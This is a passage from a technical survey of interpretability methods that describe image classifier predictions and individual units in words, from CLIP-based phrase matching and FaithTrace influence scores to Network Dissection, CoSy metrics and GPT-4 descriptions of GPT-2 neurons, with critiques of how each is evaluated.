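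In one task run by Kim and colleagues, participants saw four possible answers for a bird, each with its own heatmap. They picked the answer they thought was correct and the one they thought the model would choose. When the model was wrong, GradCAM heatmaps helped people identify its choice (53.6% of the time) but barely helped them find the correct answer (26.4%, about the same as guessing).

These studies don't show whether the bird sentences help people predict the classifier's answers. To test this, researchers could show people a set of photographs with sentences such as "because it has a red eye", then repaint the eye in a new photograph and ask whether the classifier will change its answer. They could then run the classifier on the repainted photograph to see whose predictions were correct. A control group would need to see the species names without the sentences, because many people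 could guess from the name alone which traits should matter.

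## Describing a prediction in words by matching classifier features to CLIP

The bird-sentence system learned to write from human descriptions. Newer methods describe classifiers trained only on images and labels, without needing human-written explanations. Most map the classifier's features into CLIP's shared space for images and text, then find nearby phrases. However, a phrase can be close to a photograph's features without having anything to do with the prediction.

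### Translating features into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a very simple translation works. They ran ImageNet photographs through both a classifier's encoder and CLIP's image encoder. If z is the classifier's feature vector for a photograph and e is CLIP's vector for it, training finds the matrix W and the vector b that minimise the average of

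‖Wz + b − e‖²

Moayeri and colleagues chose an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) so that it could not change the features' meaning much. To describe a new photograph, Text-To-Concept computes Wz + b and ranks phrases by their cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Maps of this kind predicted more than 60% of the variation in the target vectors for many pairs of image models. When mapped to CLIP, models trained only on ImageNet could sort images into categories they had not been trained to recognise. Some transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories. Most models were better than CLIP at naming colours, but barely better than chance at naming digits.

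Moayeri and colleagues also translated the weight vector of each ImageNet class and used GPT-2, an early language model, to turn it into a single word. For three models, crowdworkers judged the word relevant to photographs of the class in 92% to 95% of cases, so the map preserves meaning from the classifier. But "bird" would pass this test for a class of herons regardless of what the classifier uses to recognise a heron.

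*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier's features using a language model, without a list of phrases. It trains a small network on about 14 million captioned images to translate the features of a vision transformer into input for the language model. The language model then writes 1,000 sentences for each photograph, and TExplain keeps the most frequent words. This should remove words that the language model made up in only a few sentences.

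### Visible or decisive

Neither method uses the scoring head to choose its words, so two classifiers that differ only in their heads would get the same explanation for a photograph. The bird-sentence system has the same weakness.

Taghanaki and colleagues present a study with human raters as a test of faithfulness. Some raters counted how many of the ten most frequent words matched the photograph, and others judged whether the top word was relevant to the predicted class. The words scored well on both tasks, but the tasks tested how well the words describe the photograph or the class, not whether the classifier used what they describe.

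The Waterbirds results support the same conclusion. Among the words for the training images of waterbirds, "water" was much more prominent than "bird". For the test images, the two were more balanced, and "grass", "tree" and "branch" appeared. The classifier is the same for both sets of images, so the new words must come from the new photographs, although Taghanaki and colleagues interpret them as a shift in the features.

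An experiment with hidden objects gives better evidence. When the researchers covered the object with a piece of the background, the classifier often kept its answer, such as "steam locomotive", so the background was enough for that answer. TExplain's words for such a picture included "smoke", "train" and "track", which suggest which part of the background to test next.

Taghanaki and colleagues also used the words to improve the classifier. They picked out the Waterbirds training images whose top word was not "bird", masked the region that matched that word, and trained the classifier further. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 89.8% to 95.6%. MaskTune, an earlier method that masks every training image, reached 95.2%, so the main benefit of using the words was that only about a quarter of the images needed masking.

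Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, translate in the opposite direction, from text to the classifier. Their method, often called ZSNLE, trains a small network to take the phrase "an image of a" followed by a class name and predict that class's weight vector in the classifier's last layer. ImageNet provides only 1,000 such examples, and training takes about ten seconds. The network can then give any sentence a weight vector, as if the sentence were a class. GPT-2 writes an explanation while the method steers it towards sentences whose vectors are similar to the photograph's features. For a turtle that the classifier had mistaken for a volcano, the explanation included "a bright red glow".

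Sammani and Deligiannis object to aligning a text encoder with a classifier's features because the aligned encoder would replace the class weights, which the prediction also depends on. This is a fair objection to treating the result as the same classifier. But the similarity in their own method doesn't involve the predicted class either. It measures how well an imaginary class described by the sentence would fit the photograph. In one failure they report, the explanation for a pill bottle mentions caffeine and garlic, probably because of jars in the background.

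Their evaluation also favours their method. ZSNLE writes 20 sentences for each photograph and keeps the one with the highest CLIP-Score, a measure of how well a text matches an image. It is then evaluated on CLIP-Score, where it scored 30.6 and systems trained on human explanations scored about 28.5. CLIP-Score doesn't involve the classifier, but another of their measures does. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the sentence, and the measure is the cosine similarity between the classifier's features for that picture and its features for the photograph. On ResNet-50, ZSNLE scored 0.708 and the other systems scored between 0.703 and 0.710. Sammani and Deligiannis reply, correctly, that cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors and so isn't ideal for comparing meaning, but they also train their network with it.

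Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (*WeNLEX*, 2026) doubt that ZSNLE would work for classifiers with few classes, and point out that it can't handle images with several labels. Their own method, for chest X-rays, includes the picture test in training. A generator turns each explanation into an image, and training rewards the explanation if the classifier computes similar features and gives the same diagnosis for that image as for the original X-ray. This links the explanation to the classifier's output, but the generator may add details that the explanation never mentioned, as Stable Diffusion can in DEXTER.

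### Selecting the units that contribute

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, give the example of a photograph of a cat for which Text-To-Concept returned "cushions". Their method, TEXTER, returned "whisker spots". It has three steps:

1. Integrated gradients, an established method, estimates how much each unit contributed to the class score. It multiplies the unit's activation by the average gradient of the score as all the features grow from zero to their actual values. When the score is a weighted sum, this is just the activation times its weight.
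2. TEXTER takes the six units with the largest contributions and uses MACO to synthesise an image that activates all of them strongly.
3. Text-To-Concept's map translates the features of this synthetic image, and TEXTER ranks phrases by their similarity to the result.

For transformers, the method needs a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the features using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. A vision transformer assigned 11% of the synthetic images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph when the method didn't use the autoencoder, and 99% when it did.

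The first step addresses the objection about the scoring head, because different heads give different contributions. But the words now describe a synthetic image, which has the same problems as other feature visualisations. Six units may respond to many things besides the one that mattered in this photograph, and MACO's image may show any of them.

When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with TEXTER's own synthetic images, TEXTER scored highest on every measure and every model. Text-To-Concept scored highest every time they used the original photographs instead. Each method did best on the kind of picture it had used to choose its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues expected the second result, and they acknowledge that such scores don't directly measure whether the classifier used what a phrase describes.

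They also tested the phrases by altering the image. A segmentation model marked the regions that match each phrase, and the researchers either uncovered those regions step by step on a blank image or removed them from the photograph. For ResNet-50, the average class score during uncovering was 0.490 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.481 with Text-To-Concept's and 0.482 with random ones. During removal, where lower is better, the scores were 0.280, 0.308 and 0.300. TEXTER has a small advantage, and Text-To-Concept did no better than random phrases. The test can't distinguish between phrases that cover the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

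### A step in the direction of a phrase

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduced FaithTrace, which does not use the synthetic image. It ranks phrases by how fast the class score rises when the features move towards each phrase.

Let u = Wz + b be the translated features, û the same vector scaled to length 1, and t the CLIP vector of the phrase, also of length 1. Their similarity is

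s = t·û = (t·u) / ‖u‖

By the quotient rule, the gradient of s with respect to u is (t − sû)/‖u‖. The chain rule carries this back into the classifier's own feature space:

v = Wᵀ(t − sû) / ‖u‖

A small step along v makes the features more similar to the phrase. FaithTrace scales v to length 1, giving v̂. If g(z) is the score for the predicted class, then for a small step ε,

g(z + εv̂) ≈ g(z) + ε · ∇g(z)·v̂

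The directional derivative ∇g(z)·v̂ is the rate at which the score changes along v̂. FaithTrace uses it as the phrase's influence score and returns the phrases with the highest values.

For example, the imaginary waterbird classifier has features x₁ for the beak and x₂ for water, and its score is 2x₂, so the gradient is (0, 2). Suppose that CLIP's space has the same two axes, so that the map changes nothing, and that a photograph has the features (0.8, 0.6), which already have length 1.

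| | "long beak" | "open water" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase vector t | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Similarity s | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| t − sû | (0.36, −0.48) | (−0.48, 0.64) |
| Direction v̂ | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Influence score | −1.6 | 1.6 |

Text-To-Concept would choose "long beak" because it has the higher similarity. FaithTrace would correctly choose "open water". A step of 0.1 towards "open water" changes the features to (0.74, 0.68) and raises the score from 1.2 to 1.36, as the derivative predicts.

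The negative score for the beak is misleading, though. This classifier ignores beaks, so one would expect a score of zero. The score is negative because cosine similarity depends on proportions, so the features become more like "long beak" partly by having less of the water component. A negative influence score therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses the named feature as evidence against the class.

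### Results on ResNet-50

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes. All the methods chose from the same 130 candidate phrases for each prediction. These are the results for the top phrase on ResNet-50:

| Method | Mean influence score | Negative scores | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | −0.041 | 85.5% | −0.0002 | 0.0073 |
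| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | −0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | 0.0122 | 0.0258 |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.0373 | 0.0550 |

The last two columns come from larger steps, between 1% and 32% of the length of the feature vector. Insertion is the rise in the classifier's confidence when the features move towards the phrase, and deletion is the fall when they move away, each summed over six step sizes. Confidence is the sigmoid of the gap between the predicted class's score and the highest score of any other class, so it lies between 0 and 1. FaithTrace's phrases raised it by an average of only about 0.006 per step, perhaps because the classifier was already confident about many of the photographs.

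Random phrases had a negative score in 85.5% of cases, even though a language model had suggested them as suitable for the class. This is probably because moving towards almost any phrase means moving away from features that already support the class, as in the beak example. Text-To-Concept did far better than random, so similarity carries some information about influence. This makes sense because the most visible thing in an ImageNet photograph is often what the classifier needs to recognise.

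TEXTER also did better than Text-To-Concept on ResNet-50, and this comparison is reasonably fair because neither method selects phrases by influence. But TEXTER did worse on a small vision transformer trained without labels, where its top phrase had a negative score 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for Text-To-Concept.

### Choosing and scoring with the same number

No other method could have beaten FaithTrace's mean influence score. For each photograph, FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest influence score, and the other methods choose from the same list, so only the size of the gap was uncertain. The 3.6% of scores that are negative come from photographs for which every phrase on the list had a negative score, which Yamauchi and colleagues attribute to gaps in the list.

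Picking the best of 130 candidate phrases would produce a good score even if the phrases meant nothing. If the scores of random phrases follow a normal distribution, a mean of −0.041 with 85.5% below zero implies a standard deviation of about 0.039. The highest of 130 independent draws from that distribution would average about 0.06, which matches FaithTrace's mean of 0.060. The calculation is rough, because phrases for one photograph are related and the spread includes differences between photographs. Still, it suggests that FaithTrace's result is hardly evidence that the phrases name what the classifier uses.

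The insertion and deletion figures are a somewhat more independent check because they also depend on the strongest rival class, so a phrase that raised the scores of all birds equally would gain nothing. FaithTrace was not guaranteed to do best on these measures, but it clearly did on all five models. However, they move the features along the same direction v̂, so if that direction is wrong, they will be wrong in the same way.

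That direction depends on the fitted map. The version of CLIP used here has vectors of 512 numbers, while ResNet-50's features have 2,048, so the features can vary in many directions that have no counterpart in CLIP's space. The map is also fitted to photographs in which some things nearly always occur together. If the beak and water features had equal values in every training photograph, a map that computed "beak" partly from the water feature would fit just as well. A step towards "long beak" could then add water and raise the score of a classifier that ignores beaks.

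Yamauchi and colleagues tested the directions by taking a large step along v̂ and using MACO to synthesise an image with the resulting features. The image for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feather-like structures, and the one for "perched on rock" showed rocky textures. This is good evidence that these two directions correspond roughly to their phrases, since CLIP plays no part in synthesising the image. The evidence would be stronger if people had matched many such images to phrases without knowing the answers.

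### Phrases that suit the class

The list of candidate phrases is another source of plausible explanations. GPT-3.5 generates 100 of the 130 phrases from the class name alone, and a second model generates the other 30 from the class name and the photograph. If the classifier relied on a watermark in the corner of the image, probably none of the phrases would mention it.

The instructions forbid the class name, but near-synonyms can still appear. For a trilobite, FaithTrace chose "arthropod fossil", with an influence score of 2.38, over "distinctive trilobed shape", with 1.02. Moving towards a near-synonym is an obvious way to raise a class's score, but it reveals little about how the classifier recognises that class. Yamauchi and colleagues accept that a limited list weakens the approach and say better lists would improve it.

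The same problem affects their main example of a hidden bias. A classifier misclassified a jay as a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat", which had an influence score of 0.059. The other methods selected phrases such as "bird in motion", which had slightly negative scores. Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that a spurious link with the background caused the error. They may be right, but a language model asked about little blue herons would probably suggest wetlands whatever the classifier had learned. Putting the same jay on a different background and running the classifier again would show whether the background caused the error.

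### What could raise the score and what did

An influence score measures how the classifier's score would change if there were more of something, which can differ from how much that thing contributed to the prediction. Suppose the waterbird classifier used both features, with a score of x₁ + 2x₂, and a photograph had the features (0.96, 0.28). The beak contributes 0.96 to the score and the water 0.56, but the influence score is −1.64 for "long beak" and 1.64 for "open water". FaithTrace would give "open water" as the explanation, although the beak contributed more to the score.

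This can easily happen in real classifiers. ResNet-50 computes each class score as a weighted sum of its final features, so the gradient ∇g is the same for every photograph, and the photograph affects the influence score only through the direction v̂. TEXTER's contributions instead multiply each weight by the activation in this photograph, so they would correctly rank the beak first here. One could combine the two methods by checking that a phrase's direction is both influential and strongly present in the features.

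The deletion measure doesn't solve this problem, because it subtracts a step along v̂ whether or not the photograph contained the named feature. Yamauchi and colleagues keep the steps small relative to the feature vector so that the result stays close to typical features. This makes the measurements more reliable, but it doesn't distinguish features that were in the photograph from features that could have been there.

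### Tests with known answers

No one has tested whether people can use phrases from TEXTER or FaithTrace to predict what a classifier would do or to find a planted flaw. Related methods have passed tests with known answers. *TextCAM* (2025) describes an experiment with two scoring heads on the same frozen encoder, one trained to recognise shapes and the other colours. For a red ball, the correct word is "ball" for the first head and "red" for the second. TextCAM, which takes a signal from the head before matching it to words, ranked the correct word first every time. Text-To-Concept would have to give both heads the same word. The list had only six words, so the test shows that TextCAM can tell one head from another but shows little about how it would handle thousands of possible cues.

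TextCAVs is closer to FaithTrace, because it also ranks words by their effect on a class score. Its success with the four secret triggers in the 2024 competition is the best evidence so far that sensitivity to words can reveal something a classifier uses. But FaithTrace lacks the clean comparison model that TextCAVs had, so it can't rule out "wetland habitat" in the same way.

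## Labelling single units of image classifiers with words

FaithTrace and similar methods produce a new explanation for every prediction. Another approach labels each unit of a classifier once, with words such as "water" or "dog faces", and reuses the label whenever the unit matters to a prediction. Researchers have automated this labelling and developed several ways to check the results. Most of the checks concern which images activate the unit, not what the classifier then does with the activation.

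### How a unit gets its label

An early automatic method came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for individual pixels, covering more than 1,000 concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, the method enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and keeps only the positions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. It then compares this active region, M(x), with the region L_c(x) that shows concept c, summing over the images x:

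IoU(c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

IoU, or intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because the active region is so small. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a region that covers 0.5% can't score more than 0.1.

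*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example that uses whole images instead of pixels. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit responds only to the first three.

| Label | Active and fits label | Active or fits label | IoU | Share of active images that fit (recall) | Share of fitting images that are active (precision) |
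|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a unit fires on exactly the dogs and cats in a set of images. "Pet" is the right label, but if it weren't on the list of concepts, the unit would be labelled a dog detector. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reduces this problem by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The formula "dog OR cat" would then have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1 with the unit. The search starts with single concepts, adds one at a time and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring". A longer formula, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.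 Across units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, so even the long formulas fit most units rather poorly.

MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a phrase of its own. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description d that maximises

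log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of marked images. The first term rewards phrases that a person would use for these regions, and the second penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. Both probabilities come from models trained on 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 units. The phrases agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels did, but MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments "noodle dishes".

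*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses a list of words but needs no labelled images. CLIP computes how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large collection. The method records the unit's activation on the same images and picks the word whose scores most closely follow the activations, giving most weight to images that strongly activate the unit. The method can be tested on units in the output layer, because each stands for a known class. With the same images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of 267 scene classes exactly, and Network Dissection named 44%. For 500 hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the descriptions a good match.

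### Drawing what the label describes

Researchers usually check a hidden unit's label by showing people the images that activate the unit most strongly and asking whether the label fits. Bau and colleagues' raters accepted 71% of the labels for units in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people. But raters can't tell from this test whether a label is too broad. For example, "animal" would fit every image that activates a unit for pets.

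*CoSy* instead starts from the label, using Stable Diffusion XL to draw pictures of what it describes. The classifier processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. The main score, AUC, is the share of picture-photograph pairs in which the drawn picture activates the unit more, so a label unrelated to the unit should score about 0.5. A second score, MAD, is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs. In tests on output units, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

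MILAN did badly on hidden units. Its average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 in six comparisons, while CLIP-Dissect's ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. FALCON, another method based on CLIP, also scored about 0.5 on a ResNet-18. All methods tended to do worse in earlier layers. Some of MILAN's low scores may be due to the image generator, since labels such as "similar patterns" and "white areas" are hard to draw. INVERT scored highest in most of the comparisons, but it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, so it had an advantage similar to FaithTrace's.

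*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a label for a unit, draws the label with Stable Diffusion XL, measures the unit's activation and tries again, usually ten times. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its labels reached an AUC of 0.97, but the correlation between the unit's activation and how well each image matched the label, as judged by SigLIP, was only 0.08. The AUC test used the same image generator as the search, which must have raised the score. The two numbers also measure different things, since a unit can respond strongly to every picture of a dog while also responding to much else.

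### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 such metrics into one framework. Each metric compares two lists of numbers: the unit's activation on every input, and whether the label applies to that input. They start with a label that fits the unit well and damage it in one of two ways. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs it applies to, as if it were too narrow. The extra labels test adds it to random other inputs until it applies to twice as many, as if it were too broad. A useful metric should give the damaged label a lower score. These are the percentages of units for which it did, averaged over several image and language models:

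| Metric | Where researchers have used it | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ratings of the most activating images | 98.7% | 0% |
| Inverse AUC | *CoSy*, INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | *CoSy* | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, half of the inputs chosen for high activation | Descriptions of language model neurons | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% |
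| Correlation, all inputs | CLIP-based tests of image models | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Inverse AUC is the version of AUC described above. Precision also failed the first test, and accuracy failed both. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve). Correlation was also the best at telling right labels from wrong ones on units whose function was known.

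Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a dog, and half of those lose their label. The dog images that are still labelled activate a dog unit as strongly as before, and the ones that lost their label make up only about one in 2,000 of the unlabelled images, so they barely affect the comparison. A test that generates images from the label misses the same kind of error by design. If a unit responds to all pets but is labelled "dog", the generated dogs activate it fully, and the generator is never asked to draw a cat. A high score in *CoSy* therefore doesn't rule out a label that is too narrow, but a low score is still informative when the generator can draw what the label describes.

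Random deletions only crudely imitate a wrong label. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results on the second test when they used real broader categories, which makes this less of a concern. They present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes isn't necessarily good.

The labels look much worse under a better metric. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of its label in an image, across the whole range of activations. Labelling every ImageNet validation image by hand would have cost about $600 for each pair of unit and label, so they showed crowdworkers mainly the most informative images and corrected the estimate for this selection. For 200 units in two models, the average correlation was between 0.12 and 0.19, depending on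 the labelling method. Even at 0.19, a label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Crowdworkers' mistakes, which affected about 13% of answers in a pilot, probably lowered the correlations somewhat. Two newer methods built on large language models did no better than CLIP-Dissect overall. The best method was the only one that fits its labels to all activations instead of mainly the highest.

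### Labelling as learning in reverse

A label chosen on one set of images may fit another set less well. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) compares this to overfitting. Labelling reverses supervised learning, which searches for a network that matches a given human concept. It starts with part of a network and searches for a human concept that matches it. Both searches optimise a score on a sample, so the same theory can bound the error.

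The theorem assumes a finite list C of candidate concepts and n images drawn independently from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured similarity of every concept on the list is within r of its true value. If similarity means accuracy,

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

The chosen label can then be at most 2r worse than the best one on the list, since the chosen label's measured score can be up to r too high and the best label's up to r too low. With 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.01. It grows slowly with the length of the list, because it depends only on the logarithm of that length. Allowing all of Mu and Andreas's formulas of up to ten concepts would make r a little under three times as large as for single concepts.

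The bound is tight for accuracy, but accuracy is a bad measure here because if a unit is active on 1% of images, a label that never applies is right 99% of the time. For IoU, n becomes the number of images where the unit is active or the concept is present. With 500 such images, r is about 0.10, so the chosen label's IoU could be 0.2 lower than the best label's. Network Dissection accepts labels with an IoU as low as 0.04. The comparison is rough because Network Dissection counts pixels, which aren't independent, but it suggests that the guarantee is weak for rare concepts.

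Yan and colleagues also measure stability. They draw 100 new sets of images from the original set, with replacement, and label the unit again using each one. Instead of a single label, they report the most frequent labels, adding them until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied ones, including abstract words like "bibliographic", though it also found "birding" for a unit where Network Dissection had missed it.

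A second theorem bounds the probability that the collection contains the right concept. If the concept is missing, at most five of the 100 runs chose it, so at least 95 went wrong. That would be extremely unlikely if the runs were independent and each was usually right. But all 100 sets come from the same original images, so many runs can go wrong together if those images are unrepresentative. The theorem also assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other by a fixed margin. A unit that responds equally to dogs and cats would violate the margin assumption.

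Yan and colleagues call the first of these results a guarantee of faithfulness, meaning that the label is similar to the unit's activation pattern. This similarity does not show what the classifier uses.

### From the unit to the decision

"Beak" is a perfect label for the beak unit, x₁, in the imaginary waterbird classifier. Drawings of beaks would activate it, its correlation with beaks would be 1, and the label would be the same for every new set of images. But the score ignores x₁, and no improvement in the metrics could reveal this, because they compare the label only with the activation. (FaithTrace's influence scores at least involve a class score.)

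An experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that two networks can make the same decisions on every image but differ greatly in how many concepts their units can be labelled with. They replaced the 256 units of a network's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, chosen so that no information was lost. If the network then undoes the mixing, its decisions stay exactly the same. Yet the number of distinct concepts that Network Dissection found in the mixed units was 80% lower. The original units do seem to be special, since random mixtures are so much harder to label.

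Removing an object from an image doesn't show whether the classifier uses that object to choose a class if the researcher measures only the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to erase the object named in the unit's label from photographs and checked whether the unit's activation fell. This intervention can show that the object activates the unit, but the class score might not have changed.

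Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured what each unit of a ResNet-50 contributes by setting it to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. The 15 images that activate a unit most, which are all that MILAN considers, accounted for an average of 0.26% of the total effect, about nine times their share of the images. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. A label based on the strongest activations therefore describes a small part of what the unit does for the classifier.

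Labels can still help predict decisions. In an experiment with MILAN, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with random class names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting, but the gain was 3.1 points when they didn't. The labels made it possible to predict that units associated with text contributed to the classifier's errors, and the deletions confirmed this, at least for those 13 units.

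### Masking the units that readers choose

*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) uses unit labels to explain single predictions of a ResNet-18. An established method called layer-wise relevance propagation traces the class score back through the network and identifies the ten most influential units. MILAN describes each unit, the pipeline records where in the image it was active, and GPT-4 turns the descriptions and locations into a short text. For a photograph of a lake, the text mentioned water in the lower half, "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half, and "items with straight features".

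Annotators read an explanation and chose up to five units from a list of MILAN's descriptions. The researchers then masked those units and ran the classifier again. The predicted class changed in 66% of cases, compared with 20% and 19% when annotators had read texts from two systems that don't look at the classifier's units. The class's probability fell by an average of 0.34, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for the other two systems. Readers also found the pipeline's texts more convincing.

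So readers could use the text to find units that mattered, which few other studies have shown. But the test is only weak evidence that the descriptions were right, because the text and the list used the same phrases and a reader could match them without relying on their meaning. If MILAN had swapped the descriptions of two units in both places, calling a water detector "teapots" and a teapot detector "water", the text for the lake would have mentioned teapots, and a reader who looked for "teapots" in the list would still have picked the influential unit. The two comparison systems did not share the list's vocabulary in this way. Matching phrases would also explain how the method succeeded with descriptions from MILAN, which had done so poorly in *CoSy*. Repeating the experiment with shuffled descriptions would show how much of the result depends on their meaning.

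In another experiment, annotators covered the parts of the image that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the image's area. The predicted class then changed in 88% of cases, against 50% and 60% for the other systems. The words have to be meaningful for this to work, because annotators must find what they describe, such as water, in the photograph. But the pipeline's texts were much longer and also gave positions, so annotators may have covered more. Showing only the mentioned parts changed the class less often than with the other systems (66% against 80% and 84%), but longer texts have an advantage there too, because they leave more of the image visible.

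### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units have no single right label. Barez and colleagues call such units polysemantic and attribute them partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units with their formulas and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The rest had a coherent meaning, though sometimes one missing from the list of concepts. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described vertical rails. A person had to look at the images to tell the coherent units from those that responded to unrelated concepts.

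One unit that MILAN labelled responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but the description leaves out the cupcakes. In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, the label "dog faces" is too narrow, an error that tests with generated images tend to miss. Generated images of dog faces and of cupcakes would both score well, so testing either label alone would not show that it is incomplete. Polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated things like these, may matter less than their number suggests, since deleting the units that MILAN described with very dissimilar words did less damage to a ResNet-18 than deleting random ones.

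*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index for finding the units most worth investigating. *DUNE* (2026) tries to split a unit into its separate concepts, starting from the image regions that activate it most strongly. This works only if every concept appears among those regions. In Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50, one unit responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a small sample of top regions might not include the animals.

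An explanation could correctly identify such a unit as influential and still mislead readers. Suppose the unit helps classify a photograph of a husky on a carpet. A method that labels units by the images that activate them most would label this one "snow". Readers would probably believe that the classifier had detected snow, because huskies are associated with snow and masking the unit would lower the score, as the explanation implies. To catch the mistake, someone would have to label the unit using images that activate it about as much as this photograph does, or change the dog and see whether the activation falls.

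## GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2

Language models also have polysemantic units, and far more units than people could label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Their method resembles the one for units of image classifiers, with text in place of images. They published a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons.

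### Describe, simulate, compare

A neuron in a language model has a separate activation for every token it processes. The method has three steps, which Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) lay out in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*:

1. GPT-2 XL reads 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. GPT-4 receives the five excerpts that activate the neuron most, with the activation beside every token, and writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
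2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation for each token. This is the simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations.

This is more demanding than asking people whether a description sounds right, because the description has to predict activations on new text. But neurons are rarely active, so random excerpts may contain no activations to predict. The usual score therefore uses five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes the score less variable but biases it towards strong activations.

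Most descriptions scored badly, with an average of about 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). A simulation with that score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, counts 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, whose descriptions account for more than half of the variation. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but considered most of them uninteresting. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores were mostly in the early layers.

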